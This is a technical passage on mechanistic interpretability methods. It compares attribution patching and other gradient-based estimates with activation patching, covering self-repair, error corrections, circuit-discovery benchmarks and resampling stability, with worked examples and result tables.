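Some of the repair comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. The effect depends on what replaces the head's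 output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zero ablation shortened the stream every time and resample ablation did so 91% of the time.

Another part of the self-repair comes from heads that normally lower the answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. When the Name Movers are ablated, these heads have less to suppress, and the score recovers. They account for 39% of the self-repair on the Mary-and-John task.

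### When a gradient includes the compensation

A gradient can still estimate the effect of an ablation accurately when self-repair occurs. The mask gradient is computed through all later layers, so it includes any compensation that grows in proportion to the change in a head's output. It misses compensation that starts only after the mask has removed most of that output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested which of these happens in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the model's preference for the right verdict. The experimenters set these neurons to different values on a scale where 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway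 between. At each point they measured the contribution of later parts of the model to the verdict.

Of 81 later parts that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in contributions at the half points, depending on the model. On this account, the compensating parts were already opposing the neurons in the intact model, and removal only reveals that opposition. Seven of the ten heads tested on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small behaved the same way.

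The responses follow the lines only between 1 and −1, and common ablations can fall far outside that range. If a neuron's value is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, setting it to zero puts it at −4 on the scale. Below −1 the responses level off, so a gradient may predict the effect of patching well and the effect of zero ablation badly. Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair follows any simple rule. Their replacements came from unrelated text and landed at many different points on such a scale, which might explain some of the noise they saw.

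Even if the backup heads respond proportionally, they are hard to rank, because how strongly a backup responds to a Name Mover depends on both heads, and a score for one head in the intact model doesn't measure that. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested several scores on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the summed effects of removing each one alone.

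The table shows how well each score separates the eight backup heads from the other heads. Each value is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head, intact model | 0.603 |
| First-order estimate of patching, intact model | 0.650 |
| Gradient score after removing the Name Movers | 0.767 |
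| Growth in the ablation effect once the Name Movers are gone | 0.941 |
| Growth in a refined first-order estimate once they are gone | 0.938 |

In the intact model, both methods did poorly, though the gradient did no worse than ablation. Measuring each head twice, with and without the Name Movers, fixed most of the problem for both methods. The gradient version needs only a few passes for each of the two states, while the ablation version needs two runs per head. Both require knowing which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ablation version's score fell to 0.40.

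The amount of self-repair can also change with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the name in six Pythia models, and compared the models at a point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered about 0.12. Much of the difference came from the heads that suppress the name. They subtracted about 1.1 from the logit difference in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to lose.

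If other tasks show the same trend, single ablations understate a head's contribution less in large models than in the small ones where researchers usually test gradient scores. A gradient score that disagrees with ablation in a small model might then agree better in a large one. The trend in self-repair isn't enough to establish this, because the gradient may also change with model size.

### Measuring heads jointly

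*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) varies all the heads at once instead of removing them one at a time. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then adjusts all the gates by gradient descent to improve the model's predictions on a task, keeping the model's weights frozen. If every gate started at 1, the first step would follow the signed mask gradient. Later steps recompute each gate's gradient as the other gates change, whereas a score computed once uses only the gradient at the intact model.

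If a head makes no difference to the task, moving its gate doesn't improve the fit, so a gate near 1 could mean either that the model needs the head or that the head has no effect. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a weak pressure towards 1 and once with a weak pressure towards 0.

| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to keep it | Gate under pressure to remove it |
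|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps the task) | near 1 | near 1 |
| Interfering (harms the task) | near 0 | near 0 |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 |

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks in syntax, common sense and mathematics. To check the roles, they switched heads off in order of their scores. Performance fell when they switched off facilitating heads, rose for interfering ones and barely changed for irrelevant ones. Heads that earlier patching methods had identified also tended to get high facilitation scores, although this comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits.

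The roles varied a great deal between fits. On the syntax task, 68.5% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model counted as facilitating in at least one of ten fits, but only 1.4% did in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Redundancy would produce this pattern. If either of two heads is enough, the pressure to remove heads will switch one off at random, and the remaining head then looks essential. For the syntax task, there may be no single correct ranking for a gradient score to reproduce, because a head's importance depends on which other heads the model keeps.

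*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses a simpler joint measure on a model with 1,152 heads. The method switches off a random 5% of the heads, records the accuracy on 100 examples, and repeats this 200 times with different heads. A regression then estimates each head's contribution, assuming that the contributions add up and that most are zero. This takes 200 measurements instead of the 1,152 needed to remove heads one at a time, and it tests each head with some of its possible backups also off. But each head is off in only about ten of the measurements, along with more than 50 others. Two heads that back each other up are both off in only about one measurement in 400, and the method makes only 200.

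## Comparing gradient estimates with activation patching

Attribution patching, which comes from Nanda, is the first-order estimate of activation patching. If a head's output is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the contrasting one, the estimated change in loss is

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$$

The program runs the model on both prompts, saves every component's output, and runs one backward pass on the original prompt. For each component, it multiplies the difference between the two outputs by the gradient at that component. Because the formula is linear in this difference, the estimates for separate parts of an output add up to the estimate for the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this property to check methods that learn which part of a model's state to patch.

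Setting $a' = 0$ gives $-a\cdot\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$, the negative of the activation-gradient product. The mask gradient is therefore attribution patching with zero as the replacement. Kramár and colleagues cite Michel and colleagues' pruning work as an earlier use of a similar formula.

### A weak fit and a good circuit

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. For each of three tasks, they kept the highest-scoring edges as a circuit, a part of the model that carries out the task, and compared it with the circuit other researchers had worked out by hand. Attribution patching recovered the known circuits better than ACDC, a slower method based on real patching, on two of the three tasks.

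Syed and colleagues also compared the estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. A straight line fit the data poorly, explaining only 27% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.27$). Its slope was 0.531, which they interpret as a sign that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be.

The slope of 0.531 doesn't show that the estimates are too large for the typical edge. The slope of an ordinary fitted line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, and an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52. The estimates and the true effects were therefore spread about equally widely, and scatter flattened the line. Syed and colleagues have better evidence of overestimation for the edges with extreme estimates. When they moved the activation gradually from its original value to the contrasting one, the effect rose steeply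 at first and then leveled off, so a gradient taken at the original value overestimates the full effect.

Estimates can fit the true effects poorly and still recover a circuit well, because recovery only requires the circuit's edges to score higher than the rest. Suppose three circuit edges have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 and estimates of 4, 2 and 1, while five other edges have true effects and estimates of zero. The estimates rank the three circuit edges in reverse order and $R^2$ is 0.23, but any cutoff between 0 and 1 selects exactly those three edges.

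The two tests also used different standards. The fit test compared the estimates with exact patching, while the recovery test compared them with hand-made circuits, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. Estimates could agree with human judgment about a circuit while missing the effects of many individual patches.

### Missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues used exact patching as the standard throughout. They scored each head's query, key, value and output separately at every token, in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, attribution patching gave very low ranks to some queries and keys with large effects. Often the patch changed the attention weights a lot in these cases, which suggests that softmax saturation caused the low ranks.

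Their repair recomputes the softmax and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save the query.
2. Run the original prompt and save the keys and the attention weights.
3. Compute the attention weights that the new query gives with the old keys.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by the slope of the loss at that weight, and add up the products.

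For keys, the program replaces one token's key at a time and recomputes the attention weights for every query that can attend to it. An efficient implementation of the whole repair takes less compute than two forward passes.

In the earlier saturation example, an attention weight fell from 99.8% to 50%. If a new query causes that fall and the loss rises by 2 for each unit of weight lost, the true increase in loss is about 1.0. Ordinary attribution patching predicts an increase of 0.03, while the repaired estimate matches the true value. In a real model, the repaired estimate would still be approximate because it treats everything after the softmax as linear.

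A head's output is computed after its softmax, so the repair doesn't change the estimates for head outputs. For the same reason, the queries and keys that the gradient estimates missed are not evidence against the mask gradient.

The other repair, GradDrop, handles cases where a component's direct and indirect effects cancel. For each layer in turn, it blocks the gradient flowing back through that layer and computes a new set of estimates. It then adds up the absolute values of each component's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

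In the earlier made-up example, a head's direct slope was 1, its indirect slope was −1, and removing it changed the score by 0.1. If this head is in the first of three layers and its indirect effect runs through the second, blocking the first layer gives an estimate of 0, blocking the second gives 1, and blocking the third gives 0. The GradDrop score is therefore 1/2, which is five times the true effect but no longer suggests that the head has no effect.

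GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons in Pythia-12B that had been badly missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

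Kramár and colleagues check for components that the scores missed by patching random sets of low-ranked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the sets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If the effects within a set roughly add up, this gives an upper bound on the largest missed effect at a chosen confidence level.

For single prompts, they recommend both repairs. When averaging over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components, and the plain method is enough for neurons. They advise patching whole layers directly. They tested only the ranking of the components, so their results don't show how close the estimates come to the true effects.

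### How large the errors are

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. The models had between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The tasks were the Mary-and-John sentences, completing facts, and Greater-Than, where the model must continue a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

Their main measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest patching effects, divided by the range of the true effects. This error ran from 7.41% to 68.65%. The lowest figure, for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, is doubtful because, according to a note in the same table, Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers that the task needs as single tokens. The next lowest is 14.80%.

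The errors depended more on the task than on the model. All five errors on the Mary-and-John task were below 23%, and all five on factual completion were above 41%. However, the prompts also differed, because Zhang and Wang swapped names in the Mary-and-John sentences but replaced a token with a random one, a cruder change, in the other two tasks.

They also ranked all the heads for seven of the combinations. The table also shows the share of the true top five heads that attribution patching placed in its top five.

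| Model and task | Error on the top five | Top five found | Kendall's tau, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53% | 86.8% | 0.650 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07% | 87.6% | 0.568 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 77.6% | 0.409 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 81.6% | 0.350 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.68% | 74.3% | 0.582 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 69.5% | 0.687 |
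| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 47.3% | 0.719 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.35 means that the two rankings order 67.5% of all pairs of heads the same way, and a tau of 0.72 means 86%. Surprisingly, tau tends to be higher where the error is larger. This can happen because tau is computed over all heads from scores averaged over prompts and depends only on their order, while the error covers only five heads. Attribution patching on Gemma would be a poor way to find the main heads behind a fact, even though its overall ranking is the best in the table.

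The error also depends on the type of component. In a separate set of tests, the median relative error was 4% to 7% for attention heads and 4% to 6% for neurons measured after their activation function, but 33% to 35% for neurons measured before it and 42% to 45% for the whole residual stream. This supports Kramár and colleagues' advice to use gradients for small components and to patch large ones. The typical head has little effect, however, and the median for heads is much lower than the error on the top five, so it understates the error for the heads that matter most.

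Zhang and Wang also set head outputs to zero, which tests the mask gradient directly. The median error was 13.2% for GPT-2 small and 9.4% for Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task, and 19.2% for Gemma-2-2B on facts. When they instead replaced head outputs with those from another prompt, the errors were 4.9%, 13.3% and 17.0%, respectively. Zero ablation gave clearly larger errors only for GPT-2 small. For a typical head on a single prompt, the mask gradient predicted the effect of zero ablation to within 10% to 20%. Errors on the most important heads may again be larger than these medians.

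### Predicting and correcting the error

Write $\delta = a' - a$ for the displacement and $H$ for the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the head's output. The largest part of the error is usually the second-order term, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares it with the estimate itself:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\left|\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta\right|}{|\hat\Delta|}$$

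If the estimate is 0.20 and the second-order term is 0.06, the score is 0.3. A score near 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

Correcting a gradient estimate for curvature requires the curvature of the whole path from the component to the output. Zhang and Wang tried using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which was 2 to 66 times too small and had almost no correlation with the full curvature. Correcting the estimates with it produced errors above 750%.

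On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had such a large error. The score was much better at separating good from bad estimates when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest effects. One reason may be that the score divides by the estimate, which makes it unstable when the estimate is near zero.

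Adding the second-order term to the estimate gives the corrected version:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

The Hessian-vector product $H\delta$ can be computed without building the Hessian $H$. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and runs a backward pass from the resulting scalar. On Llama-3.1-8B, using this product to correct the gradient estimate reduced the top-five error on the Mary-and-John task from 19.78% to 8.42%.

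On Pythia-410M, the same correction raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%. A second-order formula can be very inaccurate when the displacement is large. Suppose an attention weight is 88% and a patch lowers the token's score by 6, reducing the weight to 2%. The true fall is 86 percentage points. The first-order estimate is 63 points, and the second-order estimate is 207, which is impossible for a weight that starts at 88%.

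The multi-step version divides the displacement into $K$ equal steps, computes the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the predicted changes:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla\mathcal{L}(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\delta$$

In the attention example, five steps give a fall of 88 points. On Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error to 18.03%, slightly lower than with no correction. On GPT-2 small, the error on the Mary-and-John task fell from 18.07% to 12.00% with one step and to 2.97% with five.

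Correcting the estimate for each head separately takes more compute than measuring the heads' true effects, as with the Hessian of the head multipliers. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that moves all the components together, computes one Hessian-vector product, and corrects each component's estimate with its own part of the result. But that part includes the component's interactions with all the others. In the earlier example, a task needs two heads and the loss is $1 - ab$. Removing either head raises the loss by 1, and the first-order estimate is exactly right. The shortcut changes each head's estimate to 0.5, half the effect of removing both.

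The paper's speed and accuracy figures don't always come from the same calculation. It reports correcting the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small in 5.8 seconds, which is plausible only with the shortcut, but its scores on a circuit benchmark come from correcting each edge in isolation.

Zhang and Wang propose computing the reliability score for every component and correcting only those it flags. But the score's numerator is already the one-step correction, so anyone who has the score can correct every estimate without extra compute. Flagging saves compute only if the next step requires more of it, as the multi-step version or a real patch does. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) more directly patches some components exactly and uses the errors found there to correct the rest.

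### A head that fell from 7th to 27th

The error can make attribution patching underrate an important head. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small ranks 7th of 144 by activation patching on the Mary-and-John task, with an effect of 0.765 on the log-probability of the right name. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The head's output differs greatly between the two sentences, so the straight-line estimate can be far off.

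The reliability score for this head is 1.32, far above the cutoff of 0.3. The one-step correction raises the head's rank to 12th and its estimate to 0.404, which is still only about half the true effect.

| Heads selected | True top heads found by attribution patching | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 15 | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 100% |

Zhang and Wang attribute the improvement in all four rows to this head. That is right for the last three, where attribution patching missed exactly one head. In the first row, however, this head ranks 12th, which is still outside the top ten, so the improvement must come from some other head moving up.

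The mistake would matter to a researcher who studies the ten or twenty highest-ranked heads, but not to an engineer who deletes the lowest 40%.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at $a$ with an average of the slopes at several points on the path from $a$ to $a'$. If the path changes only one head's activation, the estimate approaches the true patching effect as the number of points grows.

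For single heads, this is mainly useful as a check on other estimates. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so computing gradients at ten points per head takes 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Patching every head takes about 1,024 forward passes and gives each head's exact effect.

In Zhang and Wang's results, integrated gradients still had an error of 40.57% on Gemma-2-2B's factual task, almost the same as the 40.66% for the five-step correction. On Pythia-410M's Mary-and-John task, its error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35, although more points should bring the error towards zero. If two different methods level off at the same distance from the measured effects, part of that distance probably doesn't come from the linear approximation. For example, the program may have patched something slightly different from what it differentiated. The reported errors of 52% and 69% may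 therefore overstate the gradient's inaccuracy.

A version called EAP-IG takes less compute because it moves all the components along the path together. It needs only one forward and one backward pass per point, however many components there are. But each gradient comes from a model in which the other components have changed too, so the scores no longer estimate the effects of separate patches.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

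In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) keep the attribution patching formula but replace the gradient with coefficients from a modified backward pass. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Two of the changes to the backward pass apply to every model they tested.

One RelP rule applies to the activation function GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. The rule treats this factor as a constant. At $x = -1$, the output is −0.159 and the true slope is −0.083. If a patch sets $x$ to zero, the true slope gives a predicted fall of 0.083 in the output, but the output rises by 0.159. Using the constant factor, 0.159, as the slope gives the exact change. For replacements other than zero, the rule is only approximate.

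The other change treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant. Suppose a patch changes a vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Its length is 1 before and after, so the divisor stays the same, but a linear estimate from the gradient at the starting point gives a new length of 0. Large patches that turn a vector without shortening it can therefore cause large errors, and holding the divisor constant avoids them.

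Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts in eight models. The table gives Pearson correlations for four of the models.

| Model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
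| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP improved the estimates for MLP blocks in every model, with very large gains in the GPT-2 models. For attention outputs, plain attribution patching already reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.879 in six of the eight models, which left little room for improvement. It did badly in GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B, and RelP fixed the problem only in GPT-2 large. Attribution patching that works well for attention in GPT-2 small therefore may not work well in a larger model, even one from the same family. Pearson correlations depend heavily on a few large effects, so these figures can't be compared directly with Zhang and Wang's tau.

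Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, have a different aim. Their method, GIM, estimates what happens when several components change together. They start from a kind of self-repair inside a single head. If a head splits its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information, lowering one attention score just moves weight to the other token, and the output stays the same. The slope at each score is

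$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the model's output score for an answer, $a_j$ is the attention score of token $j$, $s_j$ is its attention weight, and $g_j$ is the slope of $z$ at that weight. If the two tokens have equal $g$ and the others have almost no weight, every term is close to zero. Lowering both scores would still change the answer.

GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

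- It recomputes each softmax with the attention scores halved, which spreads the weights more evenly. With scores of 6, 6 and 0, the third token's weight rises from 0.1% to 2.4%, so its different value contributes more to the slope.
- It holds the divisor in layer normalization constant, as RelP does.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Lowering $x$ from 3 to 0 lowers $x^2$ by 9, but the slope at 3 predicts a fall of 18.

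Edin and colleagues admit that halving is crude when a component affects one factor more than the other.

### Why single-head accuracy and circuit scores disagree

GIM is worse than plain attribution patching for single heads by Zhang and Wang's measure. Its top-five error was higher on 12 of 13 tasks, including 54.71% against 18.07% for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. In a smaller test over all the heads of Pythia-410M, its error was lower, at 2.6% against 4.4%. So GIM improved the estimates for the many minor heads but made them worse for the few major ones. Zhang and Wang mention only the change to the softmax when they describe their GIM program, so the full method might do better or worse.

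GIM does very well at finding circuits. The standard test is *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. The evaluator keeps the edges with the highest scores, replaces the values of all the others with those from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the intact model's performance remains. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes and takes the area under the curve of performance against size. A score of 1 means the circuits perform as well as the intact model on average, and higher scores mean they perform better.

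The table combines results from Edin and colleagues with Zhang and Wang's for the five-step correction. Dashes mark combinations without a result.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | Five-step correction | Exact patching of each edge | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
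| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.15 | – | 3.54 |

The scores in the exact patching column contain no approximation error, yet on both Qwen tasks they produced worse circuits than EAP-IG, the five-step correction and GIM. A better estimate of single-edge effects therefore doesn't always give a better circuit.

Redundancy can explain this. A circuit chosen by the exact effect of patching each head alone may leave out two heads that back each other up, and then fail. A score that reflects their joint effect misestimates the effect of each patch but assigns both heads some importance, so the circuit is more likely to keep at least one of them. EAP-IG also computes gradients while other components are changing, which may be why it outperforms exact patching here despite being less accurate about single edges.

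The scoring rule favors GIM in another way. Scores above 2 mean the circuits separate right from wrong answers more than twice as strongly as the intact model. A circuit can do this by dropping edges that work against the right answer, so the measure rewards methods that distinguish helpful edges from harmful ones. *MIB* has a second measure, which penalizes any departure from the intact model's performance in either direction. GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG on that measure.

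On both measures, the five-step correction outperformed both attribution patching and EAP-IG in five of the six combinations Zhang and Wang tested. So more accurate single-edge estimates often help in finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used *MIB*, describes two other effective approaches: combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution is unstable.

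## How much the scores change when the data are resampled

Part of the gap between a gradient score and an intervention comes from the particular examples in the sample, and more examples shrink it. The rest comes from the linear approximation and remains however many examples we add. Let $b$ be the average error of the approximation and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the estimate across examples. The average of $n$ independent estimates then misses the true average effect by an expected squared distance of

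$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term is bias and the second is noise. Suppose $b$ is −0.3 and $\sigma$ is 1.5. With 25 examples, the noise typically adds an error of 0.3, as much as the bias. With 2,500 examples, the noise falls to 0.03 and the bias is still 0.3. Scoring a fresh sample and comparing the results reveals only the noise, because the bias is the same both times. (The formula is for signed averages, since averaging absolute values estimates something else.)

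### Variation from one input to the next

Exact interventions are noisy too, because a component can matter more on some inputs than on others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one input at a time, on the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect.

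For attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that the gradient adds noise. Bias could also explain much of the high ratio of standard deviation to mean, because the gradient estimates generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects but also a smaller mean. For example, if the exact effect has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.3 even though the estimate varies less.

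A higher ratio still means that a ranking needs more examples. Suppose two heads have average effects of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across independent examples. The difference between their averages has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2/n}$, so the true gap of 0.1 is twice this standard deviation when $n = 200$. If each head's effects have a standard deviation of 1.0 instead, the same precision requires 800 examples.

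Gradient scores take little enough compute that using more examples is practical. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, ablating each head on 200 examples takes about 29,000 forward passes, while scoring all the heads by gradient on 800 examples takes the equivalent of 2,400. Of the two problems with a gradient score, noise therefore takes less compute to fix.

### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much noise affects the final circuit. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, sampling examples with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges.

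The average hides large differences between models and tasks. In the subject-verb task, the model must choose a singular or plural verb to match an earlier noun.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (Mary and John) | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues infer that circuits are harder to identify reliably in larger models. But many of the Llama circuits also reproduced the full model's answers poorly. On the names task, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 69% of inputs, compared with 11% for GPT-2 small. If the method hasn't found the edges that produce the model's answers, that would help explain why it finds different ones each time.

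The index also varies more when circuits are small. Two ten-edge circuits that share seven edges have an index of 7/13, or 0.54, so a low value may come from only a few edges near the cutoff.

Oddly, paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did, and the average index under paraphrasing was 0.799. The two tests probably differed in more than the wording, because the Llama-3.2-1B circuits had an error of 16% on the names task with paraphrased prompts and 66% with resampled ones.

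Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average index over at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Passing this test shows that the noise is low, but not that the circuit is correct, because a method that selected the same wrong edges from every dataset would score 1.

### Choices that change the target

Some of the largest differences between circuits arose when the data stayed the same and only the scoring method changed. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On Greater-Than, the reference circuit had 28 edges and came from EAP-IG, with scores summed over examples and activations replaced by their averages. Taking the median instead, and replacing activations with those from a contrasting prompt, gave a circuit of 10 edges with an index of only 0.086.

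The sizes imply that the two circuits share three edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. A third version changed the replacement but kept the sum. Its circuit had 16 edges and an index of 0.571, or 16/28, so all of its edges were in the reference circuit. Most of the disagreement therefore came from switching from the sum to the median.

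Ranking edges by their median effect instead of their mean can completely change the order, even without sampling noise. Suppose one edge has an effect of 1 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another has an effect of 0.1 on every prompt. The first has the larger mean (0.4 against 0.1) but the smaller median (0 against 0.1). More data would reduce the uncertainty in each ranking, but the two rankings would still be opposite. In the Llama experiment, all three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so the disagreement rate gives no reason to prefer one of them.

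The strongest edges appear in circuits much more consistently than the average index suggests. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, the resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The most common edge, from the second-to-last MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5% of circuits. The edge to the output from head 9 in layer 9, the Name Mover from the Mary-and-John task, appeared in 83.9%.

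### A steadier score for edges

A different score can reduce the noise without more data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replaced the integrated gradients in EAP-IG with conductance. Both methods move the input from the contrasting prompt to the original in $K$ steps and compute the gradient at each step. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total movement. Conductance multiplies each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step:

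$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g^k$ is the gradient there. The two formulas agree if the activation moves at a constant rate, but activations inside a network often don't. Suppose one moves from 0 to 9 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 0.1, and from 9 to 10 in the second half, where the slope is 2. The output changes by 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, which is what conductance gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 10 by the average slope of 1.05 and gives 10.5, so it would rank this activation above another with a true effect of 5.

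Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by the size of their patching effects, while integrated gradients may not. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole transformer, because later layers combine the branches in other ways.

The experiments used two GPT-2 models, two Pythia models, and the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. They used four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, drawn from a pool of about 10,000, and compared the circuits from each pair of samples. Conductance's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's. They did not consistently reproduce the model's behavior better, so the evidence that conductance has lower noise is clearer than the evidence that it has lower bias. Both methods used 200 steps per prompt, which takes far more compute than plain attribution patching.

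### Prompts that use different circuits

Wu and colleagues also found variation that neither more data nor a better score removes. They built a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts, which came from templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs). The circuits fell into two groups according to their prompts' templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

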